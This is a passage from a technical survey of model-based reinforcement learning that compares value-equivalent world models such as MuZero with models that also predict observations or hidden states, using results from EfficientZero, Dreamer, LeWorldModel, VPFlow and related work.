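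Rawat also describes a result by Asadi and colleagues that if V contains every function that changes no faster than a fixed rate from one state to another, the worst-case loss becomes the Wasserstein distance. This distance measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so a designer who wants a model to be safe against all these value functions needs it to predict the whole distribution of next states.

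Voelcker and colleagues placed Farahmand's iterative loss and MuZero's value loss in a single family, whose members differ in how many steps the model takes and how many real rewards go into the target. They also found a flaw that affects models with built-in randomness. A model that represents the coin toss correctly has an average loss of 0.5, because training compares one outcome sampled from the model with one from the real environment, and half the time they disagree, with a squared error of 1. The model that always leads to the middling state has an error of 0.25 every time, so it has a lower loss than the correct model. Even a model that always led to a state worth 0.6 would have a lower loss, averaging 0.26, although its average value is wrong. Voelcker and colleagues correct the loss by subtracting an estimate of the model's variance. Deterministic models have no variance, so the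 flaw does not affect MuZero's original design.

### Proper value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, removed the need to choose functions at all. A model is proper value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π, if

ṽ_π(s) = v_π(s)  for every policy π in Π and every state s

where v_π is the true value of the policy and ṽ_π is its value according to the model. The original condition compares the results of a single Bellman update. This one compares the results of endlessly many. Repeated updates reach the same values from any starting guess, so the guess, and with it the set V, drops out.

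The new condition allows errors to cancel over time. Suppose an environment alternates between two states, A and B, and gives a reward of 1 for leaving A and 0 for leaving B. With a discount of 0.9, the value of A is 5.26 and the value of B is 4.74. Now take a model in which each state leads only to itself, with a reward of 0.526 per step in A and 0.474 in B. These rewards add up to the same values, although the model is wrong about every transition and every reward. A single update from a guess of zero would reveal the difference, because it would give A a value of 1 in the environment and 0.526 in the model. Grimm and colleagues use rings of this kind, with any number of states, in their proofs.

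In the two-state ring, the agent has no choices, so a model has only one policy's values to match. Even when the agent has choices and a model must match the values of every policy, many models can do so. In the three-state example, action a leads to state 2 with probability 0.4 and never to state 3. A model could swap these two probabilities, or make both 0.2, and still give every policy its true value, because states 2 and 3 have the same value under every policy. The original condition, applied to all functions, would rule out these models, because V would include a function that is 1 in state 2 and 0 in state 3. The new condition doesn't use that function, because it isn't the value function of any policy.

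Grimm and colleagues proved a more general result about superfluous features, such as the background of an image. If part of the state never affects the value of any policy in Π, a model can give that part any behaviour. For example, a lamp in the corridor might flicker in reality but always be red in the model. But the result depends on which policies are in Π. If a policy turns back whenever the lamp is red, its values depend on the lamp, and a model in which the lamp is always red would get them wrong.

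The model still has some freedom because some of the agent's choices don't affect value. States 2 and 3 are interchangeable because nothing the agent does there can make one worth more than the other. If the choice of action affected value in every state, whatever the agent did elsewhere, the values of all policies would together determine every transition and reward, because changing the action in one state at a time would shift the values in enough independent directions. How much a model can leave out therefore depends on the environment and on how wide a range of policies it has to evaluate correctly.

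### Why the surviving models plan perfectly

If a model gives every policy its true value, its best policy is also best in the environment. Suppose the model's best policy were not best in the environment. Then some other policy would have a higher true value in at least one state and no lower value in any state. Since the model gives both policies their true values, the other policy would also be better in the model, which contradicts the assumption. If several models meet this condition, the designer can use any of them.

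The proof needs only deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, because at least one of these is always among the best. Grimm and colleagues showed that requiring models to match the values of only deterministic policies can allow a larger set of models than requiring them to match the values of all policies. They argue that, without further information about the environment, this is the largest set that guarantees a perfect plan.

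Dropping a single policy can break the guarantee. In the three-state example, suppose the designer no longer requires the model to be right about "always take a". The model could then assign a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.6 to staying in state 1 after a. It would still be right about "always take b" but would undervalue a, so the agent would choose b and earn 6.10 instead of 7.06. The dropped policy was the best one, and no check on any other policy could reveal the error.

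In practice nobody can check every policy. A four-rooms grid with 104 squares and four actions has 4¹⁰⁴ deterministic policies, which is more than 10⁶². The guarantee therefore describes an ideal, and it is mainly useful for showing which kind of shortfall from that ideal is dangerous.

Grimm and colleagues illustrated the theory in a building of this size. They trained 120 randomly initialised models to meet each of several versions of the condition, with the number of updates ranging from one to infinity. As the theory predicts, the trained models differed more from one another as the number of updates rose. They then drew the paths an agent following the best policy would take in the real building and in one of the models trained to give policies their true values. The model contained many diagonal moves, although an agent in the building can only move up, down, left or right. The model's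 errors balanced out, so its values were still right. Training on a finite sample of policies makes the values close to the truth but not exact, so some of the diagonal moves may come from that remaining error.

Another test limited the models' capacity by restricting their rank. Models trained on deterministic policies led to better plans than those trained on policies that included random choices, and the advantage grew as capacity fell. This is probably because training on only deterministic policies leaves a larger set of acceptable models, which is more likely to include one that a small network can represent.

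### What MuZero's loss bounds

None of this would bear on MuZero if its training had no connection with the condition. Grimm and colleagues derived one for a single policy, the behaviour policy π that produced the games. They measure the model's error by starting from the true values of π, applying the model's Bellman operator K times, and seeing how far the result has moved:

error = ‖ v_π − T̃_πᴷ v_π ‖

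The error is zero exactly when the model gives π its true values. The theorem is that error² ≤ C × (average loss), for some constant C. The proof combines three facts.

The mean squared difference between two random quantities is never smaller than the squared difference between their means. MuZero's loss compares predictions with what happened in individual games, so it is at least as large as the squared difference between the model's average prediction and the environment's average result.

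The error is also at most the sum of three parts: the network's own error about the value of π, the error in the value it predicts after K imagined steps, and the errors in the rewards along the way. The loss already measures the last two.

The loss compares the network's estimate for the present state with a target made of n real rewards and a later estimate, because the agent does not know the true value of π and so cannot measure the network's error directly. Each Bellman update shrinks an estimate's error by at least the factor γ, so an estimate that barely changes after n updates must already be close to the true value. Its error is at most the change divided by 1 − γⁿ.

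The proof makes several assumptions:

- All the data come from one fixed policy, and states appear as often as that policy visits them in the long run.
- The value from the tree search equals the network's own value estimate.
- The loss uses squared errors, whereas MuZero really predicts a distribution over numerical bins, and it leaves out the policy term.
- The worst value error in any state is less than g times the typical error, for some fixed number g.

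Grimm and colleagues acknowledge that this simplifies MuZero considerably. The constant C is also large. With MuZero's Atari settings (K = 5, n = 10 and γ = 0.997) and g at its minimum of 1, their formula gives a C of about 4,760, so an average loss of 0.01 would guarantee only that the error is below about 7. In an environment with chance events, even a perfect model has a loss above zero, because individual games vary around their average. The theorem therefore shows that reducing MuZero's loss lowers the limit on the error, but not that the error becomes small.

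The larger gap is that the planning guarantee requires correct values for every deterministic policy, but the theorem covers only the policy the agent was already following.

### Adding past policies to MuZero

Grimm and colleagues tried to narrow that gap by also training MuZero's model to predict the values of earlier policies. They stored 128 of these policies with their value functions and added a loss for the predictions. Because the rewards in the data came from the current policy, they used a standard correction to reweight them for each earlier policy.

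Both versions were trained on the 57 Atari games for 500 million frames, compared with 20 billion in the original MuZero experiments, with three runs per game. The modified version reached a higher median score and did better in 32 games, worse in 21 and the same in four. Some differences were large. The score rose from about 27,500 to 141,700 in *Seaquest* and fell from about 79,400 to 54,100 in *Wizard of Wor*. A statistical test across the games gave p = 0.044, so a difference this consistent would arise by chance about one time in 23 if the change had no effect.

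This result modestly supports the theory. The team tuned the new settings on *Ms. Pac-Man*, one of the 57 test games. The extra predictions might also have helped by giving the network more to learn from, even if they did not make the model a better guide to other policies. The baseline did not replay old games, and Grimm and colleagues note that replaying them may bring some of the same benefit.

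### Models that are only approximately right

The theorems so far concern models that meet their conditions exactly, which no trained network does. Grimm, Barreto and Singh replaced the equality with a tolerance in *Approximate Value Equivalence* (2022). A model qualifies if, for each policy and function, k updates in the model give a result within ε of the environment's in every state. They then asked how much an agent can lose by planning with such a model.

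Suppose that the functions in V are the agent's estimates of the values of all policies, and that each estimate is within δ of the truth. The value that the agent gives up, compared with the best possible policy, is then at most

2 (ε + 2γᵏδ) / (1 − γᵏ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, no state is worth more than 10. If the value estimates are perfect and one-step updates are accurate to within 0.01, the agent loses at most 0.2 in value. If the estimates are off by up to 0.05, that limit rises to 2.0, a fifth of the maximum value. Matching five-step updates to the same tolerance lowers the limit to 0.34, because five steps of discounting shrink the effect of errors in the estimates, although a model will usually find it harder to stay within 0.01 over five steps. These are worst cases, and an agent may do much better. The limits apply only to models that meet the tolerance for every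 policy.

A more general version of the bound shows a trade-off in choosing V. Adding functions makes V more likely to cover the values needed for planning, but it also gives the model more to match, so a small model will match each function less closely. Grimm and colleagues tested this in the four-rooms environment, varying the rank of the model from 1 to 101 and the number of randomly generated functions from 1 to 19. Among the lowest-capacity models, some that had to match only a few functions planned better than those that had to match many. A designer can therefore give a small model too much to match even without requiring it to predict observations.

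## The case for predicting observations or states as well

The guarantees for value-equivalent models apply to a model that already meets their conditions. They do not cover how much data a network needs to meet those conditions, or whether the model will still be useful if the reward changes. Researchers who want models to predict more than reward and value base their case on these two gaps.

### A few numbers per step

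The real frame corresponding to each imagined step contains 27,648 numbers, but MuZero's training targets for that step are only a reward, a value and a set of action probabilities. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) argues that these targets are too weak a signal when data are scarce. Rewards are often zero for long stretches. The value target includes the network's own noisy estimate of a later state's value. The policy target comes from a search that relies on the model, so a poor model produces poor targets.

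MuZero overcame these problems in Atari with 20 billion frames of play, but a robot or a hospital cannot supply nearly that much experience. This objection is compatible with Grimm and colleagues' argument from limited capacity, because a network may have more than enough capacity to represent a ball and still take a very long time to learn from scores alone which pixels show it.

### Reconstructing the observation

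The most direct way to use the frames is to add a reconstruction loss, which compares the decoder's image with the real one:

reconstruction loss = ‖ decoder(sₜ) − oₜ ‖²

The Dreamer agents are the best-known family that learns this way. Their model outputs a probability distribution over the next hidden state, so it can represent chance events. In simplified form, their loss is

loss = image error + reward error + β · KL(state inferred after seeing the frame ‖ state predicted before seeing it)

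KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets its weight. The image error makes the hidden state retain what is in the frame, and the KL term trains the model to predict that hidden state in advance, so Dreamer combines reconstruction with a form of state prediction. The agent then trains in rollouts of the model, and the survey *World Models* credits the series with learning complex behaviour entirely in imagination. Unlike MuZero, a trained Dreamer agent acts directly from its policy and no longer needs the model.

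Reconstruction has the weakness of counting every pixel equally. A ball that covers ten pixels of a 96-by-96 image takes up about 0.1% of the area, so a decoder can leave it out and still have a low average error. To counter this, *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) added a penalty for the worst-reconstructed pixel. Such a penalty discourages the decoder from omitting the ball, but it would also push the decoder to reproduce a flickering background. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) concludes that reconstruction can help when a task depends on geometry, but hurts when a model uses its limited capacity on details irrelevant to action.

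### Predicting the next hidden state

EfficientZero, the agent that Ye and colleagues built from MuZero, uses the frames without redrawing them. It adds a state-prediction loss over five imagined steps:

state-prediction loss = Σₖ₌₁⁵ distance( sᵏ, h(oₜ₊ₖ) )

Here sᵏ is the hidden state after k imagined steps, and h(oₜ₊ₖ) is the encoding of the real frame at time t+k. The program passes both vectors through small extra networks before measuring the distance between them. Each step now supplies a target with at least a few hundred numbers, in addition to the reward, value and policy.

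Joint-embedding models rely on this kind of prediction and can do without rewards. LeWorldModel (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) learns only from recorded frames and actions. To give it a task, the user supplies a picture of the desired outcome. The model encodes the picture, and a planner looks for the actions whose predicted final encoding is closest to the picture's encoding. Because the model is trained without rewards, the user can choose the goal after training.

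### Collapse

A state-prediction loss has a trivial solution, called collapse, in which the encoder gives every frame the same vector. Suppose the encoder gives the vector (1, 0) to frames with a ghost on the left and (0, 1) to frames with a ghost on the right. If the model predicts (0.8, 0.1) and the ghost turns out to be on the left, the squared error is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. Training can reduce this error by improving the prediction or by moving the two encodings closer together. If the encoder gives (0, 0) to every frame, a model that always predicts (0, 0) has zero error, but the hidden state no longer contains the ghost's position.

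In EfficientZero, the reward and value losses help keep the model from encoding every state as the same vector, since a constant vector cannot predict different scores. However, they preserve only differences that affect the score. In the rat experiments that Dennett recalls, the maze at first held no rewards, so these losses would not preserve any differences between states during that period.

One remedy is to treat the encoding of the real frame as a fixed target and train only the network that predicts it. EfficientZero does this with SimSiam, a method from image recognition. Other systems compute the target with a slowly updated copy of the encoder. Maes and colleagues point out that theorists have only a limited understanding of these techniques, which in general do not minimise any well-defined loss.

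Contrastive training prevents collapse by requiring the model to tell the real future frame apart from frames taken at unrelated moments, which is impossible if all frames have the same encoding. Another approach is to use an encoder already trained on other images and keep it fixed, as DINO-WM does with one trained on about 124 million images. Its encoder cannot collapse, but its model can work only with features that the encoder already represents.

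Designers can also penalise a lack of variety directly. An earlier joint-embedding model called PLDM needed a loss with seven terms to do this, and its training was unstable. LeWorldModel needs only two:

loss = ‖ predicted encoding − real encoding ‖² + 0.1 × SIGReg

SIGReg projects a batch of encodings onto 1,024 random directions and penalizes how far the values along each direction depart from a bell curve. Collapsed encodings would all land on a single point, so the penalty would be large.

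In Push-T, a task in which the agent pushes a block into position, LeWorldModel had an 18% higher success rate than PLDM. It also planned up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. In the simplest test, moving between two rooms, it did worse than both of these models. Maes and colleagues suggest that such a simple environment varies in too few ways to fill the 192-dimensional Gaussian distribution that SIGReg encourages. They also report that planning works only over short horizons.

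Even without collapse, a hidden state may support accurate predictions of observations while dropping distinctions that affect reward, as Kim notes. For example, if a dashboard light comes on unpredictably, training can lower a state-prediction loss by leaving the light out of the encoding. This is a reason to keep the reward and value losses too, as EfficientZero does.

### EfficientZero and the current standing

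The strongest early evidence for the extra loss came from Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows an agent 100,000 steps in each of 26 games, or about two hours of play. EfficientZero changed MuZero in three ways. It added the state-prediction loss, it predicted the sum of the next few rewards instead of their exact timing, and it recalculated value targets for old games. The scores are percentages of human performance, with random play at 0%:

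| Agent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 56.2% | 22.7% |
| SPR, the best earlier agent | 70.4% | 41.5% |
| EfficientZero | 194.3% | 109.0% |
| EfficientZero without the state-prediction loss | 88.1% | 34.0% |

Removing the state-prediction loss cut EfficientZero's mean score by more than half, while removing either of the other two changes left the mean just under 150%. SPR, a model-free agent that uses a very similar state-prediction loss, beat MuZero on this small amount of data without planning. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from learning a better hidden state and does not depend on search.

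The gains were uneven. The score rose from 48 to 414 in *Breakout*, but only from 1,266 to 1,281 in *Ms. Pac-Man*. In *Private Eye*, EfficientZero scored 97 and the human player scored 69,571. Ye and colleagues also ran the MuZero baseline themselves, with settings chosen for EfficientZero. In the full-data setting, they report that the extra loss speeds up training, which is a weaker claim than saying it raises the final score.

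Later agents have passed these 2021 scores, including EfficientZero V2, which keeps the state-prediction loss. In 2026 researchers still use all the main training targets. In Kim's survey, the representative methods that predict encodings date from 2023 to 2026, and the value-equivalent ones from 2020 to 2023. The classification is rough, since Kim counts EfficientZero as value-equivalent despite its extra loss. Researchers also still use reconstruction, and a fourth version of Dreamer learns to simulate Minecraft. The results of *VPFlow*, however, favour value prediction.

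### New levels and new goals

Better learning from limited data would help even an agent with one fixed goal. The other main argument applies to agents whose goals change. Training a model on the values of one task does not train it to keep information that only another task needs, but the next frame or hidden state may contain that information.

Anand and colleagues tested this with MuZero in two situations: new layouts with the same kind of reward, and new rewards. For new layouts they used Procgen, a set of 16 games with automatically generated levels. The agents trained on 500 levels of each game for 30 million frames and then played levels they had never seen. Scores run from 0 for the lowest possible result to 1 for the highest.

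| Agent | Score on unseen levels |
|---|---|
| Model-free agent with the same architecture | 0.36 |
| The same agent, also trained to predict values five steps ahead | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero with reconstruction | 0.57 |
| MuZero with contrastive training | 0.63 |
| MuZero with a state-prediction loss | 0.64 |

All three extra losses helped, and predicting hidden states helped more than predicting pixels. With contrastive training, MuZero reached its usual final score after 10 million frames, a third of the data. The extra losses made little difference with 10 training levels but a large difference with 100 or more. Learning a value-equivalent model also raised the model-free agent's score from 0.36 to 0.45, so predicting values several steps ahead is a useful training signal by itself, though weaker than the extra losses.

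For new rewards, the team used Meta-World, in which a simulated robot arm performs tasks such as picking up or pushing an object. The agents trained on 10 or 45 tasks and then attempted others, first with no further training and then after 10 million frames of practice. The table gives success rates:

| | Model-free | MuZero | MuZero with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks: training tasks | 85.2% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
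| 10 tasks: new tasks, no practice | 6.8% | 26.5% | 25.0% |
| 10 tasks: new tasks, after practice | 80.1% | 94.1% | 97.5% |
| 45 tasks: training tasks | 55.9% | 77.2% | 74.9% |
| 45 tasks: new tasks, no practice | 10.8% | 17.7% | 18.5% |
| 45 tasks: new tasks, after practice | 78.1% | 76.7% | 81.7% |

Without practice on the new tasks, reconstruction made almost no difference. After practice, the agent with reconstruction had somewhat higher success rates, but Anand and colleagues found no improvement in performance measured over the whole practice period. On this evidence, predicting observations as well helped with new levels but did not clearly help with new goals, which matter most for the argument about changing goals.

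One possible reason is that the agents collected their data while pursuing the training tasks, so even a model that predicted every frame was trained on little of what the new tasks required. Another is that the agents also had to discover the new reward, and a perfect model of how objects move does not specify whether the task is to push an object or lift it. Anand and colleagues also suggest that MuZero's training may over-represent features of the old tasks, which would make value-equivalent models poorly suited to new ones. Their experiment does not show which of these explanations is right.

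### Exploring before the task is known

Walker, Vértes and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer*, addressed the problem of narrow data by letting agents explore before giving them a task. During exploration, agents were rewarded only for curiosity. One network with fixed random weights turned each frame into a set of numbers, and a second network learned to predict them. The second network's error was high for unfamiliar frames and low for familiar ones, so a reward proportional to this error encouraged the agent to look for new situations. The team then replaced the curiosity reward with the reward for a task and continued training.

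In Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements such as gathering resources and making tools, agents explored for 150 million steps and then received the real reward for one million steps. The study compared MuZero with a model-free agent at each stage. The score averages success rates across the achievements, giving extra weight to rare ones.

| Exploration | Training on the task | Score | Reward |
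|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | Model-based | 16.4 | 12.7 |
| Model-based | Model-free | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| Model-free | Model-based | 6.2 | 9.3 |
| Model-free | Model-free | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| None | Model-based | 4.4 | 8.5 |

The agent with a model at both stages did best by a wide margin. It also beat DreamerV3, which scored 14.5 without an exploration phase, though a fair comparison would have given Dreamer the same 150 million steps. Resetting the dynamics model before task training reduced performance, and resetting the policy prior reduced it further, so the agent had carried over both knowledge of the game and habits of exploring it.

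The advantage shrank as the environments differed more. On a simulated desk with the same objects in both phases, exploration made learning faster but did not raise the final success rate. In Meta-World, where the new tasks involved unfamiliar objects, it gave a small advantage over training from scratch for about the first 20 million of 85 million frames.

These experiments support learning a model before the goal is known. They do not show that the model must predict states, because Walker and colleagues tested no MuZero agent without a state-prediction loss. Curiosity may even help a model that predicts only reward and value. With a curiosity reward, the reward in the rats' maze would no longer be zero everywhere, and predicting where it was high would require some knowledge of the layout, at least until the maze became familiar.

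### General agents contain world models

The experiments compare particular agents, but *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals, whatever its design or training. Anyone who can query such an agent can reconstruct the environment's transition probabilities from its choices.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and fixed rules, where the agent can see its current state and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent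 would succeed 80% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

The reconstruction works by offering the agent bets. Suppose that pressing a switch opens a door with an unknown probability. We give the agent the goal of pressing the switch ten times and let it choose between two ways to succeed. If its first action is "left", it succeeds if the door opens at most k times, and if its first action is "right", it succeeds if the door opens more often than that. We note the first action and repeat the bet with different values of k.

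If the true probability is 0.7, the chance of at most six openings is 35% and the chance of at most seven is 62%. The best choice is therefore "right" for every k up to 6 and "left" from 7 onwards. The point where the agent switches shows that the door opens about seven times in ten. Repeating this for every state, action and possible next state recovers the whole transition function. An agent that is only nearly optimal may switch at a slightly different point, which makes the estimate less precise. For a transition with true probability P, the error satisfies

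| estimate − P | ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for goals of depth 100 and 0.024 for depth 1,000. For a rare transition with P = 0.01, the maximum error at depth 100 is 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. A competent agent may therefore know very little about rare events, including dangerous ones.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell as the agents became competent at deeper goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a version that requires competence only on average over the bets. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends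 the result to agents that choose at random and to environments they only partly observe, and needs fewer goals for the proof.

### Why the theorem does not reach a narrow agent

A version of MuZero trained only on chess has one goal, and nobody can offer it bets about anything else. Its behaviour in pursuit of that goal may be compatible with many different environments. In the five-square corridor, for example, the best policy is to step towards the goal, even if half of all steps fail and leave the agent where it was. The agent's choices therefore don't reveal how often steps fail, though an agent that had to bet on the number of failures would need to know this.

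Richens and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They found that recovering the full transition function requires the agent's policy for several goals. They also proved that nothing can be recovered from an agent whose goals concern only the next step, since such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to succeed but not how likely it is to succeed. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) contains a related proof that, when an agent is not competent across the goals in question, a different environment can explain its policy equally well.

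The bets are also unusual goals. An agent that can fetch any object in a house is general in the everyday sense, but it may be very bad at making a door open at most six times in ten. The proof needs only a small part of the full set of goals, on the order of n bets at depth n for each combination of state, action and next state. With 20 states, 5 actions and n = 50, that is still around 100,000 bets.

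The theorem also does not favour a particular training target. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free shortcut to general agents, because any such agent must have learned a model of the world in some form. But their proof concerns the information in the agent's policy, and does not show that the agent plans with this information or that its designers should have trained it to predict states. The theorem would also apply to an agent trained only on values if it became competent at enough goals.

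### Predicting values for many goals

Defenders of value prediction can therefore reply that the problem is relying on one narrow reward, and that a model can learn the values of many goals. The Predictron did something similar when it predicted 280 values in a game of pool. Grimm and colleagues proved that each additional function a model has to match can only shrink the set of acceptable models.

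Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, studied agents that store a value for each action and goal, and worked out how many goals are enough for these values to determine where each action leads. Values contain more information than choices do. In the corridor, for example, if half of all steps failed, the value of the square next to the goal would fall from 1 to 0.91, but the best action would stay the same.

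One goal can still leave gaps. In a maze with a single rewarded exit, all squares at the same distance from the exit have the same value, so the value of an action does not show which of them it leads to. A second goal can separate them. Suppose an action leads to square X, Y or Z with unknown probabilities, and that being in each square is worth the following amounts:

| | X | Y | Z | Value of the action |
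|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Goal 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.65 |

Goal 1 shows that the probability of X is 0.5, but not how the remaining 0.5 is divided between Y and Z. Goal 2 shows that the probability of Y is 0.3, so the probability of Z is 0.2.

Letcher and colleagues proved that as many goals as there are states are enough to recover the transitions of an environment with chance events, provided that the goals are different enough. Without chance events, one goal can be enough if it gives every state a different value. Their method, P-learning, starts with a guess at the model and adjusts it until its Bellman updates agree with the agent's values. In a four-rooms building, they recovered the transitions almost perfectly from one goal when moves were predictable, from four when there was wind, and from 20 when the agent could be teleported.

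They also tested a simulated two-jointed arm, using an agent that had learned only four goals, each a position to reach. They extracted a model from the agent's values and trained new policies inside it. These policies were nearly optimal at reaching particular speeds, although none of the original goals involved speed. This is direct evidence that values learned for a few goals can support a new one, but it comes from a simple physical system in which position and speed are closely linked.

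Value equivalence was attractive because it let a small model ignore most of the environment, but each independent goal reduces how much the model can ignore. With as many independent goals as states, the model has to get every transition right, so predicting values no longer saves any capacity. The approach is most useful with an intermediate number of goals, when the designer knows roughly which ones will matter. *VPFlow* is an example, since its agents only ever have to reach a requested state, which they do using value prediction on 30 recorded datasets.

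Goals that nobody anticipated remain a difficulty. As Nayebi notes, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must represent a distinction that its goals never test. If a driver's training includes a thousand destinations but the colour of a door never affects the value of any of them, the values contain no information about the colour. A model that had to reconstruct the view would have been trained on the door as well, although it might still have got the colour wrong because the door fills so few pixels.

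## Do better state predictions make better plans?

When an agent keeps facing familiar kinds of goals, researchers can directly test whether a model that predicts states more accurately also plans better. Several groups did this in 2026.

### A model trained only on distance to the goal

The most direct comparison of training targets comes from *VPFlow*, whose agents learn from recorded behaviour to reach any requested state. The recordings contain no rewards, so the designers create them by counting steps. They pick a later state in a recording as the goal and give a reward of −1 for every step until the agent gets there. For a state d steps before the goal, the return is

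R = −(1 − γᵈ) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, the return is −9.6 from a state ten steps from the goal and −63.4 from a state 100 steps away. In Atari, MuZero has to estimate part of its value target with its own search, but here the whole target comes from the recording.

Training encodes a state, feeds the model the next 16 recorded actions, and compares the value of each imagined hidden state with the return from the real state at that step:

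loss = (1/17) Σₖ₌₀¹⁶ ( V(sᵏ, goal) − Rₜ₊ₖ )²

As in MuZero, no term compares sᵏ with the encoding of the real state. To act, the agent uses a separate policy network that turns random numbers into a sequence of 16 actions resembling the recorded behaviour. The planner searches over the random numbers for a sequence that the model predicts will bring the agent closer to the goal.

VPFlow was tested on OGBench, a benchmark of mazes and robot manipulation tasks. On 17 datasets that give the agent exact positions and other state variables, it succeeded 63.2% of the time on average, compared with 32.9% for the best baseline. On 13 datasets with only images, the averages were 37.6% and 27.5%. Because the baselines have no model, these results show that the whole system works well, but not which training target is better. The results were also uneven. In the largest maze with images, VPFlow succeeded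 10% of the time, compared with 47% for the best baseline.

The VPFlow team also ran three planners that predict hidden states: LeWorldModel, PLDM and TD-MPC2, a control agent that also predicts rewards and values. All three scored zero on 12 of the 13 image datasets. Yet *ATM* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 74% for LeWorldModel on a cube task from the same benchmark. The choice of start and goal may explain the difference. The software usually takes both from the recordings, but the VPFlow team used the benchmark's own tasks instead.

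### What the state-predicting variant shows

A cleaner test keeps the VPFlow agent but changes how its model learns. A variant trained to match the encodings of the real future states was compared with the original on four datasets. Its prediction error was lower by a factor of between ten and a hundred million, but its success rate did not improve on any dataset. In a scene with a drawer, a window and buttons, the success rate fell from 78.4% to 28.0%. In a task with a single cube and image inputs, it fell from 79.2% to zero.

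Collapse explains the zero, because the variant had no protection against it. But it cannot explain the drop to 28.0%, because the hidden state in that dataset consists of the exact state variables, so there is no learned encoder that could collapse.

Another possible cause is the loss function. The original agent learns to estimate the values of imagined states, as it must when it plans. The variant learns values only for real states but has to apply them to imagined ones, so a small prediction error could produce a large error in value. The comparison changed two things at once, and it did not include a model that learns both to match real states and to estimate the values of imagined ones, as EfficientZero does.

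In a fairer test for image inputs, reported in an appendix, the designers gave the variant SIGReg, the penalty that LeWorldModel uses to prevent collapse. This improved the variant's hidden states, but it still performed worse than value prediction. The variant continued to learn values only from real states, and it used the original agent's settings, which the designers had tuned separately for each dataset.

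The planner's search method mattered at least as much. The table gives average success over all 30 datasets for the same value-predicting model. The cross-entropy method is a common search that samples many candidates, keeps the best and samples again around them.

| Planner | Success |
|---|---|
| No search, policy only | 28.0% |
| Cross-entropy method over actions | 10.0% |
| Cross-entropy method over the policy's random numbers | 40.2% |
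| Full method | 52.1% |

The agent did worse when it searched over actions than when it didn't search, probably because it overestimated unfamiliar actions, a problem Chang and colleagues also found. LeWorldModel, PLDM and TD-MPC2 all searched over actions in these tests, so part of their failure may be unrelated to predicting states. However, the action search used settings chosen for the full method, and might have done better with different ones.

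The designers also acknowledge that the values reflect how long the recorded behaviour took, which may be much longer than necessary, and that the planner looks only 16 steps ahead. On some datasets, more search raised the predicted progress while real success fell, so a value-only model also has errors that a search can exploit.

Still, one measurement supports the theory of value equivalence quite directly. In successful episodes on an image dataset, the value-predicting model's imagined hidden states were further from the real encodings than the variant's, but their values were usually closer to the real values.

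### Errors that the planner never uses

In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) built a small world in which they could choose exactly which parts of the state a model got wrong. The agent moves on an eight-by-eight grid, where it has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state. The six that matter to the task are the positions of the agent and the key, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six describe a colour, a flickering light and two moving objects, none of which affects the task.

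Most of the models were copies of the true rules with random noise added to chosen numbers. For each model, the team measured

error = average over 10 imagined steps of Σⱼ wⱼ (predictedⱼ − realⱼ)²

Total error gives all twelve numbers the same weight w, while decision-relevant error gives the six irrelevant numbers a weight of zero. The planner tried every four-move sequence in the model and took the first move of the best sequence.

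| Where the noise falls | Total error | Decision-relevant error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| Irrelevant numbers only | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| Mostly relevant numbers | 0.152 | 0.234 | 37% |

Across 55 models, success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with decision-relevant error. A correlation of −1 would mean that the model with less error always planned better, and 0 would mean no relationship.

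Part of this result follows from the experiment's design. The planner looked up the exact value of each imagined state in a table that covers only the six relevant numbers, so noise in the other numbers could not affect it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions depend on decision-relevant information by definition, but they also measure how misleading total error can be. They tested another measure, closer to value equivalence, which is the squared difference between the values of the predicted and the real state. On the 48 models with added noise, it did as well as decision-relevant error, with a correlation of −0.98 for both.

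Which errors matter depends on the task. In the first task, a model with noise on the colour and a model with noise on the flickering light both succeeded 97% of the time. In a second task, the colour determined which of two squares was the goal and which was a trap. The model with the noisy colour then succeeded 82% of the time, while the other stayed at 97%, even though its total error was slightly higher.

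The remaining seven models were neural networks trained on recorded moves, and neither measure ranked them reliably. Both measures had a correlation of +0.43 with planning success, so networks with more error tended to plan slightly better. The network with the lowest decision-relevant error succeeded only 4% of the time. Its training had ignored the six irrelevant numbers, but it still took them as inputs. During a rollout it received its own untrained predictions of those numbers, and its outputs drifted away from its training data. MuZero is less exposed to this problem because its training feeds the model its own hidden states for five steps.

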